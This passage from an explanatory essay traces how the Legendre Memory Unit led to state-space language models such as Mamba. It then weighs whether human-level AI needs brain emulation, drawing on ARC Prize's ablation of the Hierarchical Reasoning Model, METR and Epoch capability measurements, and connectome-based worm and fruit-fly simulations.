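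The average of a sliding window changes because a new value enters and the oldest one leaves. The memory doesn't store the oldest value, so it uses an estimate, $m_0 + m_1$. This works as long as the memory is accurate. A signal that changes faster needs more polynomials, and the error grows in proportion to $\theta$ times the signal's highest frequency, divided by $d$.

The Neural Engineering Framework turns the equation into connections between spiking neurons, with the recurrent matrix $(\tau/\theta)\mathbf{A} + \mathbf{I}$, where $\tau$ is the synapse's time constant. In ordinary machine learning, the simplest version of the LMU replaces $\tau$ with the time step $\Delta t$, giving $(\Delta t/\theta)\mathbf{A} + \mathbf{I}$.

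A complete LMU layer adds a second group of units that do the non-linear work. Their state $\mathbf{h}$ depends on the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$, on their own previous state and on the memory:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = f(\mathbf{W}_x\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_m\mathbf{m}_t)$$

Training adjusts these weights, along with another set that controls what enters the memory. The memory's own matrices can keep their mathematically derived values.

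### What the LMU achieved

Voelker and colleagues mostly compared the LMU with the LSTM, which was then the most widely used recurrent network (a network that carries information from one step to the next).

| Test | LMU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a signal from up to 100,000 steps back | Almost perfect, with 500 parameters | Fails from about 400 steps, with 41,000 parameters |
| Recognising digits from pixels in shuffled order | 97.15% | 89.86% |
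| Predicting a chaotic series 15 steps ahead | Error 0.054 | Error 0.079 |

The first result is the most striking because the LMU needed no training for it, but it is less impressive than 100,000 steps makes it sound. The input was a smooth signal with no frequencies above 10 hertz, and the window was always one second long, however many steps it was divided into. About 20 numbers are enough to describe one second of such a signal, and the LMU's memory had 100.

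The digit test is harder. The network receives the 784 pixels of each image one at a time, in an order that destroys the image's smoothness, and the LMU kept only 468 numbers between steps. The best earlier recurrent network had scored 96.1 percent. The matrix mattered, since the LMU did worse when the team changed the matrix's diagonal entries by as little as 0.001 and retrained the network. With larger changes, its accuracy fell to chance.

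In comments that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer wanted at least one task that wasn't artificial. *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (Chilkuri, 2021) reports results on such a task. An LMU model classified a standard set of film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than DistilBERT, a small transformer, while using half as many parameters. Training was also faster because the memory's update is linear and never changes, so a program can calculate the memory's state for all steps at once.

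### From the LMU to language models

*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) showed that the LMU is one case of a general method. The method finds the polynomial that best fits everything a network has seen so far, given a rule for how much each past moment counts. If every moment in the last $\theta$ seconds counts equally and earlier ones don't count, the method gives the LMU's equation. Counting the whole past equally gives a different matrix and removes the need to choose a window length in advance. A network with this second kind of memory reached 98.3 percent accuracy on the shuffled digits.

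The next step was S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built around the same kind of equation:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{B}u, \qquad y = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{D}u$$

Engineers call this a state-space model, and the LMU's memory is one. In S4, training adjusts all four matrices, but $\mathbf{A}$ starts as the HiPPO matrix. In an earlier model from the same group, replacing a random starting matrix with this one had raised accuracy on unshuffled digits from 60 to 98 percent. S4 then made the calculation up to 30 times faster. It was also the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, with 88 percent accuracy. In that task, a network receives an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must determine whether a line connects two points.

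At first, nobody could explain why S4 worked. HiPPO's mathematics applied to a memory that changes more slowly as the past gets longer, and S4 had dropped that slowing. In *How to Train Your HiPPO*, Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) explained that S4 stores the past as a sum of Legendre polynomials stretched along an exponential time scale, so it too compresses a long history into a few curves.

A language model also has to keep important words and ignore the rest. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, therefore lets the input control how strongly it affects the memory. In a test that required copying certain items and skipping irrelevant ones scattered between them, this change raised accuracy from 18 to 97 percent in an otherwise identical network.

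As these models improved, less and less of the original mathematics remained in them:

| Model | Matrix that governs the memory |
|---|---|
| LMU, 2019 | Derived for a sliding window, normally left untrained |
| HiPPO's main version, 2020 | Derived for the whole past |
| S4, 2021 | Starts as the HiPPO matrix, then changes in training |
| Mamba, 2023 | Only the diagonal (−1, −2, −3 and so on) by default, then changes in training |
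| Mamba-2, 2024 | A single number, applied to the whole state |

Gu and Dao expected many other starting values to work as well in Mamba, especially with plenty of data. The state that serves as Mamba-2's memory only fades, at a rate that depends on the input. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that this made training faster but made the model less capable. For example, Mamba-2 can't keep track of whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. Mamba-3 restores that ability by letting the state rotate as well as fade.

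### How widely language models use it in 2026

State-space layers are now common in open language models, but models rarely use them alone. Lahoti and colleagues still describe the transformer as the industry standard. Its attention mechanism compares each word with all earlier ones, so it needs more memory as a text gets longer, while a state-space layer's memory stays the same size. Hybrid models use attention for exact recall and state-space layers to save memory.

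IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 use Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* (2026). The Decoder reports that Nemotron 3 can handle a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear use a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet. The nonprofit institute Ai2 also used Gated DeltaNet in the five small models it released on 30 November 2026. Their layers are 80 percent Gated DeltaNet and 20 percent attention, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

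Gated DeltaNet resembles Mamba, but Lahoti and colleagues trace it to separate work on fast approximations of attention. This affects how much credit the LMU deserves, because Gated DeltaNet seems to be the better layer. When Ai2's researchers compared designs for an earlier model, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet came first, ordinary transformers third, and hybrids with Mamba-2 fourth. Mamba-3 has since beaten both Gated DeltaNet and transformers at 1.5 billion parameters, so the order may change again. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the leading closed models contain recurrent layers. Interconnects gives about even odds that one of them does, but calls this a total guess.

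Researchers have put the LMU itself to smaller uses. *Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model* (2026) applies it to forecasting wind speed, and *Parallel Delayed Memory Units for Enhanced Temporal Modeling* (2025) adapts it for medical signals and animal sounds.

Brain modelling did influence Mamba, since the HiPPO paper built on the LMU's equation and noted that the LMU's inventors had been modelling spiking neurons. But the brain inspired the problem more than the solution. The equation comes from a standard engineering approximation of a delay, and the HiPPO paper rederived it from the mathematics of curve fitting, without modelling neurons. Someone could probably have found it without studying brains, though as far as the record shows, it entered machine learning through people who did.

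### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, thinks the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns that each learn models of whole objects. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, is turning this theory into open-source software called Monty.

Monty learns an object by moving a small sensor over it. On a mug, for example, the sensor reports the colour and curvature at each point, and a learning module stores these features at their positions in a three-dimensional map of the mug. To recognise an object later, the module keeps a list of possible objects and orientations, predicts what the sensor should find after its next movement, and gives more weight to the candidates whose predictions were correct. Several modules with their own sensors can combine their guesses by voting, so they need fewer movements.

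*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects. Monty recognised them in orientations it had not seen, learned from few views, and added new objects without forgetting old ones. It also needed far less computation to learn than a vision transformer, a standard type of image-recognition network.

These abilities are useful, and large neural networks are still poor at some of them. But part of Monty's advantage comes from the simulator, which provides the distance to each surface and the sensor's exact movements. Monty avoids forgetting because it stores each object in a separate map. Hawkins expects the same mechanism to explain abstract thought, with columns moving through maps of concepts instead of objects, but the tests on mugs and spoons provide no evidence about that.

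### Language models that use spikes

Brains run on about 20 watts, partly because neurons use less energy when they aren't firing. Developers of spiking language models hope for a similar saving. If most units in a network are inactive at any moment, suitable hardware can skip them, and when a spike has size 1, the hardware can do an addition instead of a multiplication.

Zhu and colleagues introduced SpikeGPT in 2023, with up to 216 million parameters. They estimated that, on chips that can take advantage of silent units, it would need about 20 times fewer operations than a comparable model. The SpikingBrain family, which began in 2025, consists of language models converted from existing ones. Its developers trained the first two further on about 150 billion tokens, far less text than training from scratch would take. In the smaller one, which has 7 billion parameters, about 69 percent of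 the spike signals were zero. It began answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer.

The speed-up comes from replacing full attention with mechanisms whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, as a state-space model's does, and not from the spikes. The developers ran everything on conventional graphics processors, and the energy saving from spikes is an estimate that assumes different hardware. Because the models started as ordinary transformers, their knowledge of language came from the usual training on text. So far, spikes may reduce the energy needed to run language models, but there is no sign that they make the models more capable.

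### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore company, published a network with only 27 million parameters. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, the paper describing it, reports nearly perfect results on hard Sudokus and large mazes, and better scores than much larger language models on the ARC puzzles described earlier. The developers attributed these results to a design based on the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details.

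ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competition, checked both HRM's score and the explanation for it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) gives HRM a score of 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 41 percent that Sapient reported on public ones. A score of 32 percent is still impressive for such a small network. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM solved 2 percent.

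ARC Prize's team then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a plain transformer of the same size | Lose about 5 points at most |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Gain 13 points |
| Run eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that aren't in the test | Fall from 41% to 31% |

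So the two-speed hierarchy contributed little. Even the five points may overstate its benefit, because the hierarchical network used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds gained more than 15 points even when it was tested with only one.

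The last row shows that the model learned most of what it needed from the example pairs of the puzzles it would be tested on. It received each puzzle's identification number instead of seeing the examples alongside the question, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data. A brain-inspired design ought to capture a person's ability to solve a new ARC puzzle straight after seeing three examples.

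Later work supports the same conclusion. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) drops the hierarchy and its biological justification, and uses one tiny network that repeatedly revises its answer. The network has 7 million parameters and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell. Its internal state does not always settle once the model has found the answer, as it is supposed to.

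### How much has AI really borrowed?

A sceptic can say that AI has taken few useful ideas from neuroscience, and those loosely, and that people often add the biological story afterwards. For example, DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program used experience replay, which means it learned by repeatedly revisiting stored memories of past games. Hassabis and colleagues link this to the way the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin introduced the technique in 1992 to speed up learning, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The attention mechanism in transformers shares its name with a human ability but came from work on machine translation.

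The best reply is that some borrowings were genuine and important. Kunihiko Fukushima based a 1980 image-recognition network directly on the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar design to read handwritten digits in 1989, and its descendants dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew partly out of theories of how animals learn. Its mathematics later helped neuroscientists explain the firing of dopamine neurons.

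These examples also copied the brain only loosely. LeCun's network used the same weights at every position in the image, which the cortex has no obvious way of doing. This doesn't weaken the case for borrowing, which doesn't depend on a faithful copy. A bigger problem is that the strongest examples date from a time when engineers had few other sources of ideas and computers could test only small networks. Engineers today can try thousands of designs and keep whatever scores best, as the steady disappearance of the LMU's matrix from its descendants illustrates. A new idea from neuroscience now has to improve on what that search finds. The most convincing way to show that it does is to remove the idea and measure how much worse the system gets, as ARC Prize did.

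## The case that human-level AI does not need the brain

Engineers may be able to do without the brain altogether if they can try thousands of designs and keep the best. On this view, intelligence is something a system does, and any mechanism that does it is enough. Engineers can get such a mechanism by training large networks on data, and the trained networks are already near the goal. The usual comparison is with aircraft, which don't fly the way birds do. Even Schons, who wants researchers to emulate brains, uses this comparison to explain how a language model can finish a sentence as a person would without having a brain's architecture.

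### How good the comparison with flight is

The comparison between aircraft and birds is sound on the main point. People wanted to fly long distances, and fixed wings with a separate engine turned out to be enough. An airliner can't perch on a twig or live on insects, but it doesn't need to do either to carry passengers. A machine could likewise reach human-level AI while lacking much of what brains do. Its designers could still borrow ideas from the brain without understanding it in detail. Wilbur Wright got the idea of twisting an aircraft's wings to keep it level partly from watching birds, and he didn't need a detailed knowledge of their biology to use it.

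The analogy between aircraft and AI is weaker when it comes to what engineers know before they build. The Wright brothers measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel before they built their 1903 aircraft. AI developers can predict fairly accurately how much better a larger network will get at predicting text, but they have to train it to find out which abilities it will gain.

Some critics doubt that a machine can be intelligent. The 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender says there is no foundation for the underlying assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. That was a fair complaint in 1955, but it doesn't support brain simulation, which needs the same assumption. Training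 has also made the precise description less necessary. For example, neural networks learned to translate sentences well, though nobody had written down exactly how to do it.

The biggest difference is that aircraft don't use anything birds produce, whereas language models got most of their knowledge from text that human brains produced. Schons remarks that they had to take in the whole internet to become useful. A closer parallel would be an aircraft that learned to fly from millions of recordings of birds. The success of language models therefore shows that engineers don't need a model of the brain, but not that they could have succeeded without text that human brains had produced.

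### How near trained networks are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

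$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, because $p$ is one half when $t = h$. A model is more reliable only on much shorter tasks. If $\beta$ were 0.7, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 10 hours or less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour.

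The growth rate is more trustworthy than the number of hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

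METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR tried tasks that call for judgment, the models did worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its own researchers, and staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. Faisal says that every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

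*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary employment. It uses 240 freelance projects, from 23 fields, that clients had paid for. Human judges compare an AI's finished work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 percent. Nearly half of the failures were poor-quality work, and over a third were incomplete or malformed. These results are more than a year old and predate models such as Opus 5.5, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

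Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that graders check the output against a list of everything they would expect from an employee, so 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over. In October the best two models averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

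Models may earn the easier points first, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that 65 percent of the job is done. But the test also hides some progress by leaving out work that AI can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because a model could usually do it at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from the AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to models. At 80 percent reliability, the models' time horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. The tasks may explain some of this gap, because employees probably try things that no model or person could do as described. But the gap is too large to dismiss,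 and it fits what METR and Epoch found about messy work.

Together, the results support describing AI as near human level on work with a clear brief and a checkable result, but not yet on work that requires deciding what is worth doing.

### One system, many tasks

Eliasmith built Spaun to explain how one brain can switch among many tasks, and Spaun 2.0 can perform 12. General-purpose models now switch among far more.

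In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. The business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a notoriously hard humanities course and do original academic research. Mollick then called the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

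Like Spaun, language models can switch tasks without changing their weights. An instruction changes what they do by changing the activity inside the network, much as Spaun 2.0 holds an instruction in working memory. But Spaun's designers had to supply every basic operation, while a language model learns its operations in training, including many that nobody thought to list.

"Jagged" means that the abilities are uneven. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weakness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 points on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Fable 5.1. People's abilities are uneven too, so unevenness alone doesn't rule out human-level ability.

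A more serious weakness is that models often fail to switch tasks without being told to. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A good researcher would have stopped analysing the results and checked the set-up. Spaun does not help with this problem, since it changes task only in response to a symbol or one of its rules.

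Engineers have mostly solved flexible switching without simulating a basal ganglia, but how brains do it remains an open question. A language model's success does little to explain which brain areas route information or why a silent count takes people a third of a second, which Spaun was meant to account for.

### The reply: brains do more with less

Defenders of the brain-based approach answer that trained networks get their results by brute force, while brains use far less energy, learn from far less experience and keep learning throughout life. This is true to some extent, but a machine that needs more energy and training data can still have human-level ability. These differences are a reason to improve AI, but not, by themselves, a reason to think that AI needs a simulated brain.

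The brain's energy advantage is clearest in learning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training one large language model took 2.79 million processor-hours. At 700 watts per processor, that is about 2,000 megawatt-hours. A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, less than 1/500 as much. But a company trains a model once and then runs it for millions of people, whereas every person has to learn separately.

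A trained AI model can answer a question using no more energy than a human brain would. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the answer. The energy per prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. A model that works on a problem for hours uses far more.

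Simulating a brain would make the energy problem worse. Schons's estimate of 20,000 graphics processors for the simplest kind of human brain model implies a power draw of about 14 megawatts, at 700 watts per processor, or 700,000 times what the brain uses. The brain saves energy because of its physical construction, which a program running on ordinary chips doesn't reproduce. Chips that work more like neurons might help, but they could also run other kinds of AI.

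Children learn a language from less than 100 million words (Warstadt et al., 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because children also see, touch and try things out, and the model also learns law, medicine and many programming languages. But the gap is far too large for these differences to explain. Epoch's staff noticed a similar problem when they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the group's style of graphic. It still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

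BabyLM was a competition to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. The winning entries, which were modified transformers, beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests. Many other teams imitated childhood by ordering the material from easy to hard, and most gained little or nothing. So engineers can reduce the need for data without copying the brain, though no such model has come close to what a 13-year-old can do. The brain evidently has a better way of learning from little data, and finding it would be very valuable. In that case, AI would need the brain's learning method, which Byrnes and others want to borrow, and a simulation with frozen weights doesn't contain it.

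**Continued learning** is the most important of the three because it affects ability as well as cost. METR compares its time horizons to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do, since neither the people nor the models in its tests know the project beforehand. An employee becomes skilled by learning from mistakes, and after a few months is no longer a new hire. A model with fixed weights can keep notes, but it has to reread them every time.

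Developers can change the weights after release, but new knowledge tends to overwrite old. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general questions it could answer before. Its score on the general questions fell by 89 percent when training could change all the weights, and by 71 percent with a common lighter method. When the team changed only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent and the model learned just as much. This was a single experiment on one kind of learning, and learning facts is far from learning a trade, but the remedy again came from engineering.

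Brain simulations are no closer to continual learning than other AI systems, because the largest ones leave out plasticity. To build a simulated brain that keeps learning, researchers would first have to work out how synapses change over hours and days, and AI might then be able to use that solution without simulating the rest of the brain.

### Which is likely to come first

Schons's dates for mice and humans assume that emulation of a smaller animal succeeds first.

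| Milestone | Estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a fly or young fish | In three to eight years | Schons |
| Emulation of a mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Schons |
| Emulation of a human, but not of a particular person | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |
| AI stops failing one Epoch researcher's tasks | By the end of the decade | Anson Ho of Epoch |
| Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Cotra |

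The last row comes from Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic's progress was probably already at least twice as fast as before AI began contributing much to research. If faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up progress again, the curve becomes very steep. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it is best read as the early end of the range.

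Naam's figures allow a more cautious calculation. If the true horizon on real work is only 16 minutes, and human-level AI would need a horizon of at least a working month (about 167 hours), the horizon would have to double 9.3 times. At METR's rate, that would take less than three years. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly. If they double once a year, they would reach a month in about 2036. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is 2048, and horizons would reach a month after that only if they took more than 27 months to double. A month-long horizon may not be enough for human-level AI, and trends can stop. But AI could be far less capable than METR's chart suggests, improve several times more slowly, and still reach human level before a human brain is emulated.

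Advances in AI would speed up emulation too, though perhaps not by much. Schons is sceptical because the slow steps involve handling tissue, and the chemistry can't be sped up. A 2026 analysis of whether emulation could help with AI safety reaches a similar conclusion. It forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, with emulation coming later. According to the analysis, even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and tracing neurons became free, a human emulation would probably take another year or more, because researchers would still have to work out how neurons change, test the whole process on mice and scan a human brain. Budgets as large as those for AI could bring emulation forward, but the analysis concludes that this funding is unlikely to come in time.

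The same analysis estimates how much an investment of $100 million in emulation research would speed up AI. Let $T$ be the number of years until human-level AI, $F$ the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $S$ the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and $I$ the investment. Neuroscience then accounts for $FT$ years of progress, and the investment buys a fraction $I/(ST)$ of that:

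$$\text{time saved} = FT\times\frac{I}{ST} = \frac{FI}{S}$$

The analysis puts $S$ at $1–2 billion, so $I/S$ is about 7 percent of a year. It sets $F$ at 3 percent, because neuroscience contributed little to most major advances in deep learning and almost nothing to those of the past five years. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days.

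The value of $F$ is debatable, but even if neuroscience were responsible for all progress in AI, the formula would give only 25 days. The assumption that results arrive steadily, in proportion to spending, matters more. It is reasonable for incremental work but unreliable for rare discoveries.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that research towards emulation would reveal how parts of the brain work long before anyone could copy a whole one, and that engineers could combine this partial knowledge with their own methods to build brain-like AI. For example, a team studying fish might discover the rule that determines which synaptic changes last. An AI company could try that rule in an artificial network within weeks, without waiting for a human connectome.

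Bostrom's point is consistent with the 2026 analysis's view that emulation probably won't come first, but it casts doubt on the estimate of a day. The analysis does allow for a breakthrough, with a 20 percent chance per decade of one that saves five years, but only by raising $F$, which is still multiplied by the 7 percent. If $100 million, well spent, instead raised the chance of such a discovery by one percentage point, the expected saving would be 18 days, over 20 times the central estimate. Nobody knows whether one percentage point is realistic, and given the recent record of neuroscience in AI, it may be too high.

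## Does the wiring diagram determine the behaviour?

To copy a brain, researchers need to know how much of an animal's behaviour follows from its connectome. If the wiring and a simple rule for how neurons respond are enough, a scan provides most of what an emulation needs; otherwise, researchers must also measure whatever the scan misses. They can now test this on small animals, starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*.

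### The worm

OpenWorm is an open science project that builds software models of the worm, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped decades ago. *OpenWorm* (2014), the paper that introduced the project, describes its goal as a family of models that scientists can adapt to particular questions. A later overview by Sarma and colleagues (2018), also titled *OpenWorm*, explains how the project joined c302, a system for modelling networks of neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulation of the worm's body in fluid or gel. Researchers can cut connections in the software and see what changes. These tools are useful, but they have not produced a digital worm whose wiring makes it behave like a living one.

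BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in China published in December 2024, gets closer. Each of its neurons has many compartments, and its body has 96 muscles. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the simulated worm senses how concentrated food is, its neurons respond, its muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. It moves much like a real worm, and altering its synapses changes how it moves.

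But the wiring did not produce this by itself. The team's paper, excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), describes a model of 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. After the team built these neurons and connected them as in the real worm, the network still lacked realistic activity, so they adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, to fit measurements from living worms. BAAIWorm therefore shows that the worm's wiring is compatible with worm-like movement, but not that the wiring is enough to produce it.

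### A fly brain built from its connectome

The fruit fly is a better test because biologists know what many of its neurons do and can switch particular ones on or off in living animals. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 neurons built from the FlyWire connectome, a map of the adult fly's brain. Building it required four things: which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, the sign of each neuron (whether it excites or inhibits others), and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The signs come from software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from electron microscope images.

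Every neuron follows that equation, plus a second one that makes its input fade:

$$\tau_m\frac{dv}{dt} = -(v - v_{rest}) + g, \qquad \tau_s\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

The input $g$ fades with a time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage $v$ responds more slowly, with a $\tau_m$ of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, the program adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to the $g$ of each neuron it connects to, or subtracts that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts and has to rise by 7 millivolts, to −45, for the neuron to fire.

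One spike through a connection of ten synapses adds 2.75 millivolts to $g$, but $g$ fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.43 millivolts. A single spike would need about 162 synapses to make the next neuron fire. Six neurons with ten synapses each, all firing 100 times a second, would raise the voltage by about 8 millivolts on average, which is enough to make the next neuron fire.

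Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100.

The most convincing results are predictions of things nobody knew. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which biologists had thought attracted flies to mildly salty food, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. The team confirmed this in flies whose Ir94e neurons they could switch on with light. In the circuit that controls how flies groom their antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same target, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model made the surprising prediction that only the first group would activate the target strongly, and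 recordings from real flies confirmed it.

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent were right, but many were easy. In one experiment, the team activated 106 types of neuron one at a time to see whether the proboscis moved, and the model was right about 101. Only 14 types moved it, so someone who always predicted "no movement" would have been right about 92. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is far better than guessing. Excluding this experiment, its accuracy was 84 percent.

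The failures show what the model lacks. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect, and its predictions were wrong for a type of neuron that probably works by releasing others from inhibition. It also has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), no hunger and no chemicals that spread beyond synapses. Shiu and colleagues warn that, in recordings from the worm, activity spreads through the nervous system in ways that anatomy alone doesn't predict well.

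### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the demonstration works. The program repeats four steps:

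1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads a few output neurons that the engineers picked by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, one group triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
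4. Controllers that already know how to perform these movements apply them to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The last step produces much of what a viewer sees. In a living fly, the circuits that coordinate the legs are in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. FlyWire covers only the brain, so Eon used controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model determines when the simulated fly walks, turns or grooms, and the controllers coordinate its legs.

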